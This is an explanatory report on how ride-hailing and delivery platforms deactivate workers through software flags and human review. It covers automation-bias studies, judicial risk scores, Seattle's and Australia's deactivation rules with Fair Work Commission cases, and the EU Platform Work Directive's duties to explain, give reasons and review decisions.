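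Reviewers can also clear guilty drivers. If the second reviewer rejected a tenth of the correct flags, nine more fraudsters would keep their accounts.

A better detector could protect honest drivers as well as a good reviewer does. If it wrongly flagged only 0.4 per cent of them, about 40 would lose their accounts, even without a review. But a detector that flags fewer honest drivers might also catch fewer fraudsters.

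### When do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. People may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or they may act on wrong advice, which in deactivation decisions means that honest drivers lose their accounts.

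Some groups resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These rates are not directly comparable with the 95 per cent in the example, because they may count trials in which the advice was correct. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI misses.

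Motivation may partly explain why some studies find automation bias and others do not. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants had no stake in the task or knowledge of it; some had to predict whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on work that matched their own jobs. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations.

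However, expertise doesn't always protect people from AI errors. In a 2020 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

A platform's reviewers are like the experts in that checking flags is their job. But a wrong decision mostly harms the driver, and a reviewer with a daily target may have little reason to look closely. The studies therefore give no reliable estimate of how many wrong flags such a reviewer would confirm. They suggest that the number depends on things the platform controls, such as workload and whether anyone checks the reviewer's work for mistakes.

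### What judges do with risk scores

American courts use algorithms to estimate whether defendants will reoffend or miss a hearing, so researchers have been able to study how people respond to such scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports mixed results. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People who rarely change their predictions in response to advice adopt fewer of the algorithm's errors but also correct fewer of their own.

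Green and Chen (2019) had participants assess defendants with or without a risk score. According to *Man and machine*, participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The score reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also reports a racial disparity, but says the experiment showed no gain in accuracy.

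Real judges depart from the software fairly often. In one field study in the review, judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a pretrial risk tool, 70 per cent of the time. Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their earlier habits. A platform that tested its reviewers only in their first month could therefore get a misleading result.

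A person who overrides an algorithm's score is not always correcting an error. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice. The review suggests that bias against people from other groups may explain part of this. A deactivation reviewer could similarly give the benefit of the doubt only to drivers who write fluent English.

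Some judges do better than the algorithm, according to a 2025 study in the same review. They seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. Adding this information to a statistical model improved its predictions of the better judges' decisions and worsened its predictions of the weaker judges' decisions. This supports the European data protection authorities' view that a reviewer should consider more than the software's output. A driver's explanation of a detour is this kind of information, but it helps only if the reviewer asks for it and judges it well.

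### What do surveys and reversals show?

Human Rights Watch (2025) based its Texas figures on a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers. About 40 of them reported that an algorithm had deactivated them, and about 20 of those were later cleared. The sample was not random, and Human Rights Watch warns that the results cannot be generalised to other workers. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, while some who had permanently lost their accounts may have left platform work and been harder to reach.

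Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 workers in Texas and 12 other states, according to *US major companies violate gig workers rights* (2025). Interviews can show how a wrongful block happens and how it affects the worker, but not how common such blocks are.

The survey results also do not separate accounts blocked by software alone from accounts that a person reviewed first. Workers usually cannot tell which happened, because the same message appears on their phone either way.

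In New York, the Independent Drivers Guild, a workers' organisation that Uber partly funds, helps drivers challenge deactivations. In Documented's article *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, the Guild said that more than 4,000 of the city's drivers got their accounts back in one year. It also claimed that every driver whose case went to arbitration returned to work. The Guild was responding to a critical survey of 341 drivers, and it questioned whether the responses were genuine.

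The four thousand reinstatements in New York suggest that many initial decisions were mistaken or at least harsher than necessary. But calculating an error rate would require the total number of deactivations. The Guild also chose which cases to take to arbitration, so its perfect record there may not be representative of the rest.

Uber says it deactivated 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021, but that figure doesn't show how many of the deactivations it reversed. Even an overall reversal rate would be hard to interpret, because a platform could lower it either by making better decisions or by making complaints so difficult that few workers bothered.

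### Seattle regulates the reason and the procedure

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers Uber's food delivery business but not its ride-hailing service, according to Legal Newsline. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, companies must publish a deactivation policy reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. They must also follow set steps before most deactivations, give workers the records behind the decision, and let them challenge it. These duties concern the grounds, evidence and procedure for deactivation rather than who makes the decision.

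In Seattle, app-based workers must normally receive notice 14 days before a deactivation and again on the day it takes effect, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Resources*. The early notice lets a worker point out a mistake before losing any income, but it is not required for egregious misconduct.

The ordinance also bans some reasons for deactivation outright. According to Uber's *Seattle deactivations policy*, the company cannot deactivate delivery people for refusing offers, for working too few hours or solely because of a score based on customer ratings. The last ban would have ruled out the rating blocks that the Dutch regulator condemned, whether software or a person had imposed them.

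Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, sued to block Seattle's deactivation law, arguing that it was too vague and that it violated the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to block it. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026), 249 workers had sought information about the law since January 2025. City staff had helped more than 30 workers regain access to the apps and had made companies redo the deactivation process correctly in more than 20 instances.

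The numbers are small and do not give a success rate, because some of the 249 may only have wanted to know their rights. Until the end of May 2027, the city may investigate whether a company followed the procedure, but not whether it had a permissible reason. Workers who dispute the reason must first use the company's own complaints process and then sue. The reactivations so far therefore show what a city can achieve by enforcing only the requirements on notice, records and procedure.

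Better data may come from the companies, which must send Seattle aggregated figures every quarter. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* sets rules for counting how long each deactivation lasts. It is unclear whether the city has published any of these figures.

### Australia requires a valid reason and a human

Australia gave platform workers protection against unfair deactivation in 2025. The Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for workplace disputes, hears their claims and can order a platform to reopen an account. To qualify, workers must have worked regularly for six months and earn less than a set limit, which was A$183,100 a year when HR Legal (2025) described the scheme. They must also meet at least two of three conditions: low bargaining power, low pay and little control over their work.

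The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024) sets out the process. As first made, it generally requires a platform to take these steps:

1. Warn the worker in writing and explain the problem.
2. If the problem continues, send a preliminary notice that allows the worker to respond and to request a discussion.
3. Have a human representative consider the response, and make any further inquiries that are reasonably warranted.
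4. Close the account only for a valid reason that the platform considers, on reasonable grounds, to be established.

Under Australia's Code, the platform can skip the warning in urgent cases, such as fraud or a danger to health and safety. It may also suspend the worker before sending the preliminary notice, and the Code does not expressly require a person to make that decision. The EU rule does, so it is stricter on suspensions, but the Code is stricter later in the process, when the platform must have a valid reason and a human must consider the worker's side.

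This process does not cover serious misconduct, but the worker can still dispute whether the misconduct happened. The government amended the Code in June 2026, after many of the deactivations in the published cases.

### How have the Australian cases ended?

The Fair Work Commission seems to number applications in sequence. If so, case 384, filed on 30 December 2025, suggests that it received nearly 400 in the first ten months. That case ended with an order for lost pay after Uber did not contest that it had acted unfairly (Fair Work Commission, 2026). The number of workers would be somewhat lower. In April 2025, for example, one driver filed two applications over the same deactivation, numbered 38 and 53, according to another Fair Work Commission decision.

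Workers have won for several reasons. The Fair Work Commission ordered reactivation in *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025) because Uber had not complied with the Code. *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025) ended with reactivation and compensation for lost earnings. In a case reported by HR Leader, Uber's warnings lacked required information, and the company had not made the further inquiries the driver's response called for. Its records were too weak to prove the conduct passengers had complained about.

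Platforms have also won cases. FairWork Mate's *Application by the Applicant*, an automated summary of a 2026 decision, describes an Uber driver whose claim failed after three complaints about his driving. FairWork Mate reports two other failed claims. In one, the Commission upheld a driver's deactivation over reports of substance abuse, although the driver had completed more than 16,000 trips. The other failed without any examination of fairness because the worker had not worked regularly for six months. The Federal Court also dismissed a driver's challenge in November 2026, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026).

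The published decisions don't give a reliable success rate because many disputes end before a hearing. According to an opinion piece in Owner Driver, the Transport Workers' Union (TWU) got dozens of workers reactivated before their cases reached the Commission, and workers without representation had lost. Platforms may settle the claims they expect to lose and defend the rest, which would make the published results more favourable to them than the outcomes of all disputes.

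Uber argued that the Fair Work Commission could not order lost pay for a driver once Uber had reopened the driver's account. The Commission rejected this argument in September 2025 because a platform could otherwise reactivate workers during proceedings and deny them any real compensation, according to TWU's *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025).

Uber also objects that the laws put passengers at risk. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that the company raised its concerns with Safe Transport Victoria, a state regulator, after one of the Fair Work Commission's decisions. The objection is serious because, if a platform loses over defective notices, the Commission may reopen the account of somebody who did what passengers alleged. In one case over complaints of sexual misconduct, the Commission ordered reactivation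 after finding that Uber Eats had not followed the Code. But the Code lets a platform suspend a worker at once in a dangerous case and investigate afterwards, so protecting passengers rarely requires it to skip the process.

### The reviewers who could not consider the explanation

An appeal by Umair Ayyub, a delivery driver in Canberra, shows how a review can fail even when people take part in it. Uber Eats deactivated Ayyub's account in July 2025 because of low ratings, after more than 5,800 completed deliveries. In April 2026 a three-member Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission ruled that the deactivation was unfair and ordered Uber Eats to reverse it. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* describes the findings.

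Software handled everything up to and including the preliminary notice. A review team in the Philippines or India then assessed Ayyub's response, but could consider only five prescribed matters. The reviewers could not take into account his explanations that parking in Canberra was difficult, that traffic caused delays and that deliveries to apartment buildings took longer.

More time per file or better training would not have helped the reviewers much, because the company's rules excluded the information that might have changed the result. The judges who outperformed an algorithm did so by using information it lacked, which the reviewers were not allowed to do. The Full Bench held that the Code requires the platform to weigh everything relevant to the case, and that only a "human actor" can make that judgment.

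The ratings were weak evidence. Only 7.2 per cent of deliveries received any rating. Before the preliminary notice, 20 of Ayyub's last 100 rated trips had negative ratings, nine of them without an explanation. Uber Eats required 85 per cent satisfaction, so Ayyub would have met the requirement on those trips if five of the 20 negative ratings had been positive. One negative rating came from a merchant who complained that Ayyub had no delivery bag, but Ayyub gave unchallenged evidence of always using one.

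### Why the reason may matter more than the reviewer

The Full Bench also found the 85 per cent threshold unreasonable as Uber Eats applied it. The company introduced the standard in late 2024 but did not tell Ayyub until February 2025, and it counted ratings from before that date. It never told drivers how it combined a running score with a separate test of the last ten rated trips. After the final warning, Ayyub's satisfaction rating reached 85.7 per cent, but earlier ratings kept the overall score below the threshold.

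A careful reviewer with plenty of time could have applied this standard correctly and still closed the account. To prevent that, a law has to let somebody challenge the standard itself. Seattle's law bans some reasons for deactivation and requires company policies to relate to safe and efficient operations, and Australia's requires a valid reason. The EU's human-decision rule has no equivalent test. It would have required a person at Uber Eats to decide on Ayyub's account, but it does not specify how low or how reliable a rating must be to justify closing an account.

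Other Australian cases also depended on whether the platform could support its accusation. In October 2025 the Fair Work Commission ordered Uber to reactivate a driver after finding that the company had not established the serious misconduct it alleged. A careful human reviewer might have noticed the lack of evidence earlier, but would not have supplied it.

A rule requiring a valid reason can be weak too. Two earlier Commission decisions had accepted the 85 per cent threshold, but the drivers in those cases represented themselves, while Ayyub had the support of the TWU and a barrister. The Code also makes some complaints hard to answer. If a customer reports something that would justify deactivation and the worker does not adequately address it, the Code treats the reason as established. A driver accused of rudeness on an unrecorded trip may have little to offer except a denial, and whether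 that is adequate depends on who judges it.

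## What explanation and reasons must the platform give?

Article 9 of the European Union directive covers what a platform must disclose before a deactivation. Article 11(1) adds three duties once the platform has made a decision, except towards self-employed people who count as business users.

| Duty | What it covers | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance disclosure (Article 9) | Automated systems in use and the grounds for deactivation | First working day, before relevant changes, and on request | Written document |
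| Explanation (Article 11) | Any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported | Without undue delay | Oral or written |
| Contact person (Article 11) | The facts, circumstances and reasons behind such a decision | None stated | Discussion with a human |
| Statement of reasons (Article 11) | Serious decisions, including deactivation and refusal of payment | The day the decision takes effect | Written |

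### What workers must know in advance

A platform must disclose its grounds for deactivation, the main parameters its automated systems use, their relative importance, and how a person's data or behaviour influences decisions. A platform that tells drivers "fraud" leads to deactivation should therefore also tell them, for example, that the software considers route length and cancelled trips, and which counts for more.

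Each worker gets a concise description of the systems that directly affect them and can ask for a detailed one. Workers' representatives get the detailed description before the platform starts using a system, so a union could object to a rating threshold before anyone lost an account because of it.

The platform must also inform people before it makes changes that affect working conditions or how it monitors their performance. Under such a rule, Uber Eats would have had to tell Umair Ayyub, the Canberra driver, about its 85 per cent satisfaction standard before introducing it. But Article 9 does not specify whether a platform may count ratings from before the announcement, and it does not require the grounds to be reasonable.

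### The three duties after a decision

The right to an explanation covers minor decisions as well as deactivations, if an automated decision-making system took or supported them. The preamble to the European Union directive extends it to "the lack of a decision", so a driver who has uploaded a new licence but is still blocked could ask why nothing has happened. The platform must give the explanation in clear and plain language, but probably only when someone asks for it.

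The contact person must be a human, so a chatbot is not enough. Article 11 requires this person to have competence and authority, which implies access to the file but not necessarily the power to reopen the account. An employee who can only repeat the original message would not meet the standard. The platform may appoint the employee who made the decision. That employee would know the case best but might be inclined to defend the result.

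The platform must give written reasons, without waiting for a request, when it restricts, suspends or closes an account, refuses payment, changes someone's contractual status, or makes another decision that affects essential aspects of the working relationship. If an employee suspends a driver for suspected fraud at two in the morning, the platform has until the end of that day to send the reasons. They can be brief, but should identify the suspicion and the trips involved. If the platform later closes the account permanently, that is a new decision and needs its own reasons.

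Article 11(1) does not specify how detailed the written reasons must be. The platform's reply to a later request for review must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", but this is weak support for arguing that the platform need not be precise before then. A driver who does not know what they are accused of can hardly explain why the platform should review its decision. The preamble also refers to people requesting a review when they find the reasons unsatisfactory, which implies that the reasons should be detailed enough to assess.

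### Why "taken or supported" matters

Under the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's reading of Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a platform that proves meaningful human intervention does not have to explain the software's logic, and the prohibition in Article 22 does not apply. Uber proved such intervention for the driver it had interviewed, so it did not have to explain the logic in that case.

Such a driver can still demand a copy of their personal data, since that right does not depend on who made the decision. But a list of trips does not show which ones the software flagged as suspicious, or why.

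Under Article 11 of the directive, a platform must explain a decision that software supported, even if a human made it. Article 10(5) requires a human to take every decision to suspend or close an account. If Article 11 were limited to solely automated decisions, a platform that complied with Article 10(5) would never have to give reasons under Article 11 for suspending or closing an account.

"Supported" should cover a risk score on the reviewer's screen or a draft decision written by an AI system. A fraud flag that only places a file in the queue is less clear. A court would have good reason to call it support, because the flag determined whose account the employee examined and probably which trips they looked at first. The platform could argue that the employee investigated independently and that the flag played no part in the decision.

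### Metikoš's objection to the Dutch reading

The legal dispute over the GDPR is about the words "those cases" in Article 15. The article refers to automated decision-making under Article 22 and requires information about the logic "at least in those cases". The Amsterdam court read these words as limiting the right to automated decision-making under Article 22. Metikoš argues that they can equally refer to automated decision-making in general, and finds the same ambiguity in the German and Croatian texts.

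The court also relied on the article's reference to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22. It reasoned that this reference could not merely explain what "profiling" means, because paragraph 4 does not mention profiling. Metikoš replies that the heading of Article 22 does mention it, and that paragraph 4 does not expressly mention solely automated decisions either. The same argument would count against the court's own reading. The European guidelines the court cited confirm a right to information about solely automated decisions but do not expressly exclude other decisions.

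These points show that the wording is open to interpretation, but not that the wider reading is correct. The narrow reading also gives companies a clearer limit, since almost every business decision now involves some software.

Even on the narrow reading, the SCHUFA judgment helps drivers whose reviewers almost always follow the score, but it doesn't help a driver whose reviewer gave the score considerable weight and also considered other evidence. In countries that have not implemented the directive, that driver still depends on how the courts read Article 15.

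### What counts as a sufficient explanation?

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the most detailed guidance on explanations under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied even suggested that CK had very good credit.

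An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company provided nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered the duty fulfilled. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended disclosing the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended disclosing a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

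The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. A company cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The explanation must help people give their point of view and contest the decision. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

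The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A platform might similarly tell a courier that the software would not have flagged the account if the average rating had been 4.6 instead of 4.4. This works well for a simple threshold. With a model that uses hundreds of inputs, the platform has to choose which changes to mention, and some would be useless to the worker, such as telling a driver that the software would have raised no suspicion if they had not worked at all that month.

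The word "actually" also means that the platform must give the real basis for a flag. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the favourable result it had given CK. If a platform's software flagged an account mainly because two drivers shared a phone, the platform cannot explain the flag by citing a few detours it noticed afterwards.

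The judgment concerns decisions under Article 22(1), so it does not settle Metikoš's dispute with the Amsterdam court about decisions that software only supports. It also interprets the GDPR rather than the directive. But the directive uses much the same terms to require transparent and intelligible explanations, and its preamble promises a higher level of protection. Courts will therefore probably treat *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as a minimum for explaining the software's part in a decision under Article 11.

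The platform must also explain the employee's part in the decision. A complete explanation under the directive would cover what the software found and why the employee agreed with it.

### Can a platform keep its fraud checks secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion. A company that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting it and decides how much that person may see.

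The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already rejected Uber's complete refusal to explain. According to Metikoš, the companies could still withhold part of the information, so Eurofound overstates the ruling when it says that trade secrets cannot justify withholding information relevant to an explanation. According to BDK Advokati, the court also noted that the GDPR's exception for the rights of others applies only to the copy of a person's data, not to information about automated decision-making. The CJEU has since required a balance of interests for that information too, so a platform can now have its secrecy claim considered.

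Article 11 of the directive contains no exception for trade secrets. Article 21 lets national courts order a platform to disclose confidential evidence, provided they can protect it. A judge could, for example, examine the full fraud rules and give the driver only the relevant part. But this power exists only in legal proceedings, and most drivers will have to rely on what the platform has told them when deciding whether to sue.

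Platforms also object, as Uber did in Amsterdam, that detailed reasons help fraudsters avoid detection. This concern differs from commercial secrecy because the fraud would also harm passengers and honest drivers. An explanation given to one driver could reach thousands of others through a messaging group. The CJEU has suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, but this makes the problem worse because it can come close to revealing the threshold.

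A driver needs to know what they are accused of, and the platform can usually tell them without revealing how it found out. If the accusation is that they faked a trip, the platform should name the trip, because an innocent driver may have no idea which one it was. Doing so gives away little to a driver who did fake it, since they already know. Exceeding a threshold explains why the software flagged the account, but an employee who accuses a driver of fraud should also have evidence of dishonesty.

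Sometimes the evidence and the method are harder to separate. Suppose a platform detects location-faking software from a trace the software leaves in the phone's data. The platform can list the times when the driver appeared to jump several kilometres in a second, and keep the trace secret. That is probably enough for most drivers, but one with a faulty phone might need an expert to examine the trace. A court could allow the examination under conditions that protect the method.

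Passenger complaints raise a similar difficulty. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* treats other people's personal data the same way as trade secrets, so an authority or court must balance the interests. A platform may have good reason not to identify a passenger who reported threats. But if it also withholds which trip the complaint was about, a driver who made 15 trips that day may be unable to respond usefully.

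### A bad and a good statement of reasons

In this invented case, software flags 11 of a driver's trips in March for unusually long routes. An employee investigates and closes the account. The platform could send this message:

> We have detected fraudulent activity on your account, in breach of our terms. Our specialist team has carefully reviewed your case and permanently deactivated your account. This decision is final.

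According to BDK Advokati, Uber sent similar vague messages to three of the drivers in the deactivation case and told them that it would not reactivate their accounts. A driver who receives such a message can deny the accusation but has nothing specific to answer. The reference to a specialist team gives the driver no information about the case.

The platform could instead write:

> We are closing your account today, 4 April, because we believe you deliberately lengthened trips to increase the fare, which section 3.2 of our deactivation policy prohibits. Our software flagged 11 of your 164 trips in March because you drove much further than the route suggested in the app. The attached list shows the date, both routes and the extra fare for each trip. When we called you on 2 April, you said that the North Bridge was closed. City records show a closure from 22 to 31 March, so we have disregarded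 the three trips you made on those dates. The records show no closure during the other eight trips, which cost passengers an extra €38.40 in total. Two of those passengers complained that you refused to follow the suggested route. The employee who made this decision compared the routes with traffic data and read both complaints. Evidence of an earlier closure, or of passengers asking for a different route, could change our conclusion. We have not disclosed the exact distance that triggers a flag, because drivers could use it to avoid detection. You can discuss this decision with our contact person or ask us to review it. Instructions are attached.

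The driver can contest the second statement because its claims can be checked and answered with evidence. For example, city records might omit an emergency closure, and the driver might have a photograph of a police cordon on 12 March. A passenger might have asked to stop at a cash machine. The driver could also accept all the facts and argue that €38.40 over eight trips does not show intent to cheat.

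The statement also shows what the employee considered, so the driver can more easily notice omissions. If the driver had mentioned a second closed road during the call, the driver would see that the employee had ignored it. Keeping the threshold secret does little harm here, because the driver has to explain eight particular routes and does not need to know exactly when the software raises an alarm.

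Writing such a statement takes longer than sending a standard message, but most of the work is in the investigation. An employee who has investigated the case already has the list of trips, the traffic data and the driver's explanation. If the employee cannot provide these details, the platform probably does not have enough evidence to close the account for fraud.

### Are purely human decisions outside Article 11?

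The right to an explanation covers only decisions that an automated decision-making system took or supported. It does not apply, for example, if a hospital reports to a care platform that a carer has stolen from a patient, and a manager believes the report and closes the carer's account without consulting any automated system.

It is less clear whether the duty to give written reasons covers decisions made without software. In the list of decisions that require reasons, the words "taken or supported" by an automated system expressly qualify only decisions about accounts, and not any refusal of payment, any decision on contractual status or any other decision affecting essential aspects of the relationship. On a literal reading, the platform would have to give a cleaner written reasons if a manager refused to pay for one job without using software, but might not have to if the manager closed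 the cleaner's account in the same way.

The carer could try to avoid this odd result by arguing that losing the account affects an essential aspect of the relationship, and so falls within the last item on the list. The platform could reply that this reading would make the words "taken or supported" pointless for account decisions. It could add that the whole list should concern automated systems because Article 11 is in the directive's chapter on algorithmic management. The platform's reading fits the structure of the directive better, but the carer has a serious argument based on the wording.

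Few deactivations will be purely human in this sense. A digital labour platform by definition uses automated monitoring or decision-making systems, and its managers will usually look at ratings, trip records or past warnings before closing an account. The monitoring system that produces these records can also count as an automated decision-making system if managers use its results to decide on accounts, even if the platform argues that the records are only evidence.

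A platform that wants to avoid giving reasons may claim that an employee acted without help from software. The worker cannot easily disprove this, but a court can order the platform to disclose its internal records under Article 21. A log showing that a fraud alert prompted the review would undermine the claim.

Even without Article 11, someone who loses an account through a purely human decision has some rights to information. They can request their personal data under the GDPR, and an employee may be entitled to reasons under national dismissal law. Under Article 23 of the directive, people who believe that a platform ended their contract because they exercised their rights under the directive can demand substantiated grounds in writing, whether or not software was involved. National legislators could also require platforms to give workers written reasons for every deactivation.

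## How can a worker have the decision reviewed and corrected?

A worker who disagrees with a platform's reasons can ask it to review the decision. Article 11(2) of the EU directive gives the platform two weeks to reply in writing, and Article 11(3) requires it to correct any decision that infringed the worker's rights. The platform handles both steps itself. Articles 18 to 24 cover courts, regulators and penalties.

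### Who can ask for a review?

The right covers every decision that the platform has to explain or justify under Article 11, so a courier can use it against a refused payment as well as a suspension. It does not cover self-employed people who count as business users. According to the preamble, workers can ask for a review if they find the explanation or reasons unsatisfactory. They do not have to show that the platform broke the law. The directive sets no deadline for asking.

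Wray (2026) argues in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, that workers can also contest shadow-banning, where a platform stops offering someone work without telling them. Wray relies on the directive's preamble, which mentions "the lack of a decision". Article 11(2) mentions only decisions, so a platform could dispute this reading.

A union can make the request on a worker's behalf, as far as national law or practice allows. Representatives of self-employed people can do so only to protect personal data. Austria objected to the wording on representatives in June 2024, according to a Council of the European Union document that collects comments from ten governments. Austria thought the wording implied permanent representatives, which self-employed people there do not have, and preferred an earlier version under which anyone the worker authorised could act. The final directive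 kept the wording Austria opposed.

For drivers who work through a fleet company, the platform would have to review the decision, because it runs the software. Wray concludes that the two companies would need to share responsibility. Wray also cites a report by a Commission expert group, which did not consider the option of going to court enough for these drivers.

### What must the reply contain?

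The platform's reply to a request for review must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A reply saying only that the platform has reviewed its decision and stands by it would not meet this standard. If a driver accused of taking detours sends a photograph of a closed road, the reply should explain whether the platform accepts the photograph as evidence and, if not, why.

Article 11 is titled "Human review", but its second paragraph requires only that "the digital labour platform" review the decision. The Commission describes the right as access to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A human must still decide whether to lift a suspension, because a refusal prolongs the suspension and so falls under the human-decision rule. A worker who was refused a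 payment would have to rely on Article 11's title and the preamble to argue that a human must review that decision.

### A deadline that expires before the reply

The platform's deadlines for replying and for correcting a mistake start from different events. Suppose a platform suspends a driver's account on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The platform suspends the account |
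| 10 March | The platform receives the request for a review |
| 15 March | Last day to correct the decision, two weeks after its adoption |
| 24 March | Last day to reply, two weeks after the request |

The platform's deadline for correcting the suspension therefore falls nine days before its deadline for telling the driver whether the suspension was wrong. The two deadlines coincide only if the driver asks for a review on the day of the decision. A driver who asks on 16 March still has the right to a review, but the correction deadline has already passed.

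The timing is worse if the platform decides on 1 March to close an account on 20 March, because the correction deadline is still 15 March but the platform has until 20 March to send written reasons. It is also worse if a worker complains about the lack of a decision, because there is no adoption date from which to count the deadline.

Read literally, Article 11(3) requires the platform to find its own mistakes, because the duty to correct them does not depend on a request for review. A two-week limit therefore makes some sense for a platform that checks its decisions without being asked. If the platform discovers the mistake only on 24 March, it must still reopen the account at once, and the driver can argue that the delay caused additional loss.

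A platform that misses the two-week deadline should still have to reopen the account, rather than pay compensation and keep it closed. The article provides for compensation where "such rectification is not possible", and missing a deadline does not make rectification impossible. The platform can reopen an account on 24 March as easily as on 15 March, and it should not gain an advantage from its own delay. However, "such" could refer to rectification within the two weeks, so a platform might argue that it only has to pay compensation after that. Wray, who also counts the deadline from the original decision, writes that the platform must compensate the worker if it is "too late to rectify" the problem.

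A court could remove the conflict by counting the two weeks from the outcome of the review, which would give the platform until 7 April. The wording makes this difficult because the sentence begins with "the decision referred to in paragraph 1", meaning the suspension, and "the decision" at the end presumably means the same thing.

Under Recital 49 in the preamble to the European Union directive, platforms should correct decisions "without undue delay", and the two-week limit applies only to the reply. This supports correcting a decision as soon as a review reveals a mistake, but a recital cannot override the deadline in the article.

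The draft that the ten governments examined in June 2024 already contained the same deadline, and the Council of the European Union document records no comment on it. It is unclear whether the laws in Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania repeat the problem or solve it. About half of the countries without a law were debating one at the start of December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Their legislators could still solve the problem by keeping the two-week limit and requiring platforms to reopen an account on the day a later review reveals a mistake.

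### Correcting the decision and the software

For a suspended driver, correction normally means reopening the account, which does not replace the income lost in the meantime. Article 11(3) mentions compensation only where correction is impossible, so a platform might argue that it owes nothing once the driver is back at work. Uber made a similar argument in Australia, and the Fair Work Commission rejected it. In the EU, the driver could reply that the lost weeks are impossible to correct, and could also rely on Article 18, which provides for adequate compensation for damage.

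The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the software or no longer using it. This duty applies "in any event", so a platform cannot avoid it by compensating the worker. If software misreads the expiry date on a new type of driving licence, the platform has to fix the software as well as reopen the account of the driver who complained.

The platform should also reopen the accounts of other drivers affected by the same error, because the duty to correct does not depend on a request. But those drivers may never learn that the error was widespread. Article 11 does not require the platform to publish the outcome of a review or to tell the driver who complained what it has changed.

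### What the internal review leaves out

The reviewer does not have to be independent of the platform, and can even be the employee who suspended the account. That employee would have to admit a mistake to reverse the decision. Article 11(2) also does not expressly require the reviewer to have the training and authority that the contact person needs.

The directive gives drivers a right to discuss the decision only after the platform has made it, so it does not guarantee them a hearing beforehand.

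The platform also does not have to pay the worker during the review. A driver who normally earns €600 a week would lose almost €2,000 between 1 and 24 March. If the platform misses the deadline for its reply, the account does not reopen automatically, so the driver has to complain to an authority or go to court while still out of work.

### National dismissal procedures

Under Article 11(4), the review does not affect disciplinary and dismissal procedures in national law, collective agreements and practice. If those procedures entitle an employed courier to a hearing or notice period, the platform cannot offer its internal review instead.

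National time limits also keep running while the worker waits for the platform's reply. In Germany, an employee generally has three weeks from receiving written notice of dismissal to challenge it in court. A courier who received notice on 1 March would have to sue by 22 March, two days before the platform's reply was due in the example above, and could lose the case by waiting for it.

Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid ground for reducing the general protection that platform workers already have. Stawiska reports that unions nevertheless expect some countries to weaken their labour laws.

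### Can a platform still deactivate someone for a weak reason?

A platform can comply with Articles 10(5) and 11 and still close the account of a courier with excellent ratings. Suppose it announces in advance that it will close the account of any courier whose average rating falls below 4.8 out of 5. An employee examines the file of a courier with a rating of 4.78, considers the courier's explanation, closes the account and sends full written reasons. When the courier asks for a review, another employee sends a precise reply with all the ratings attached.

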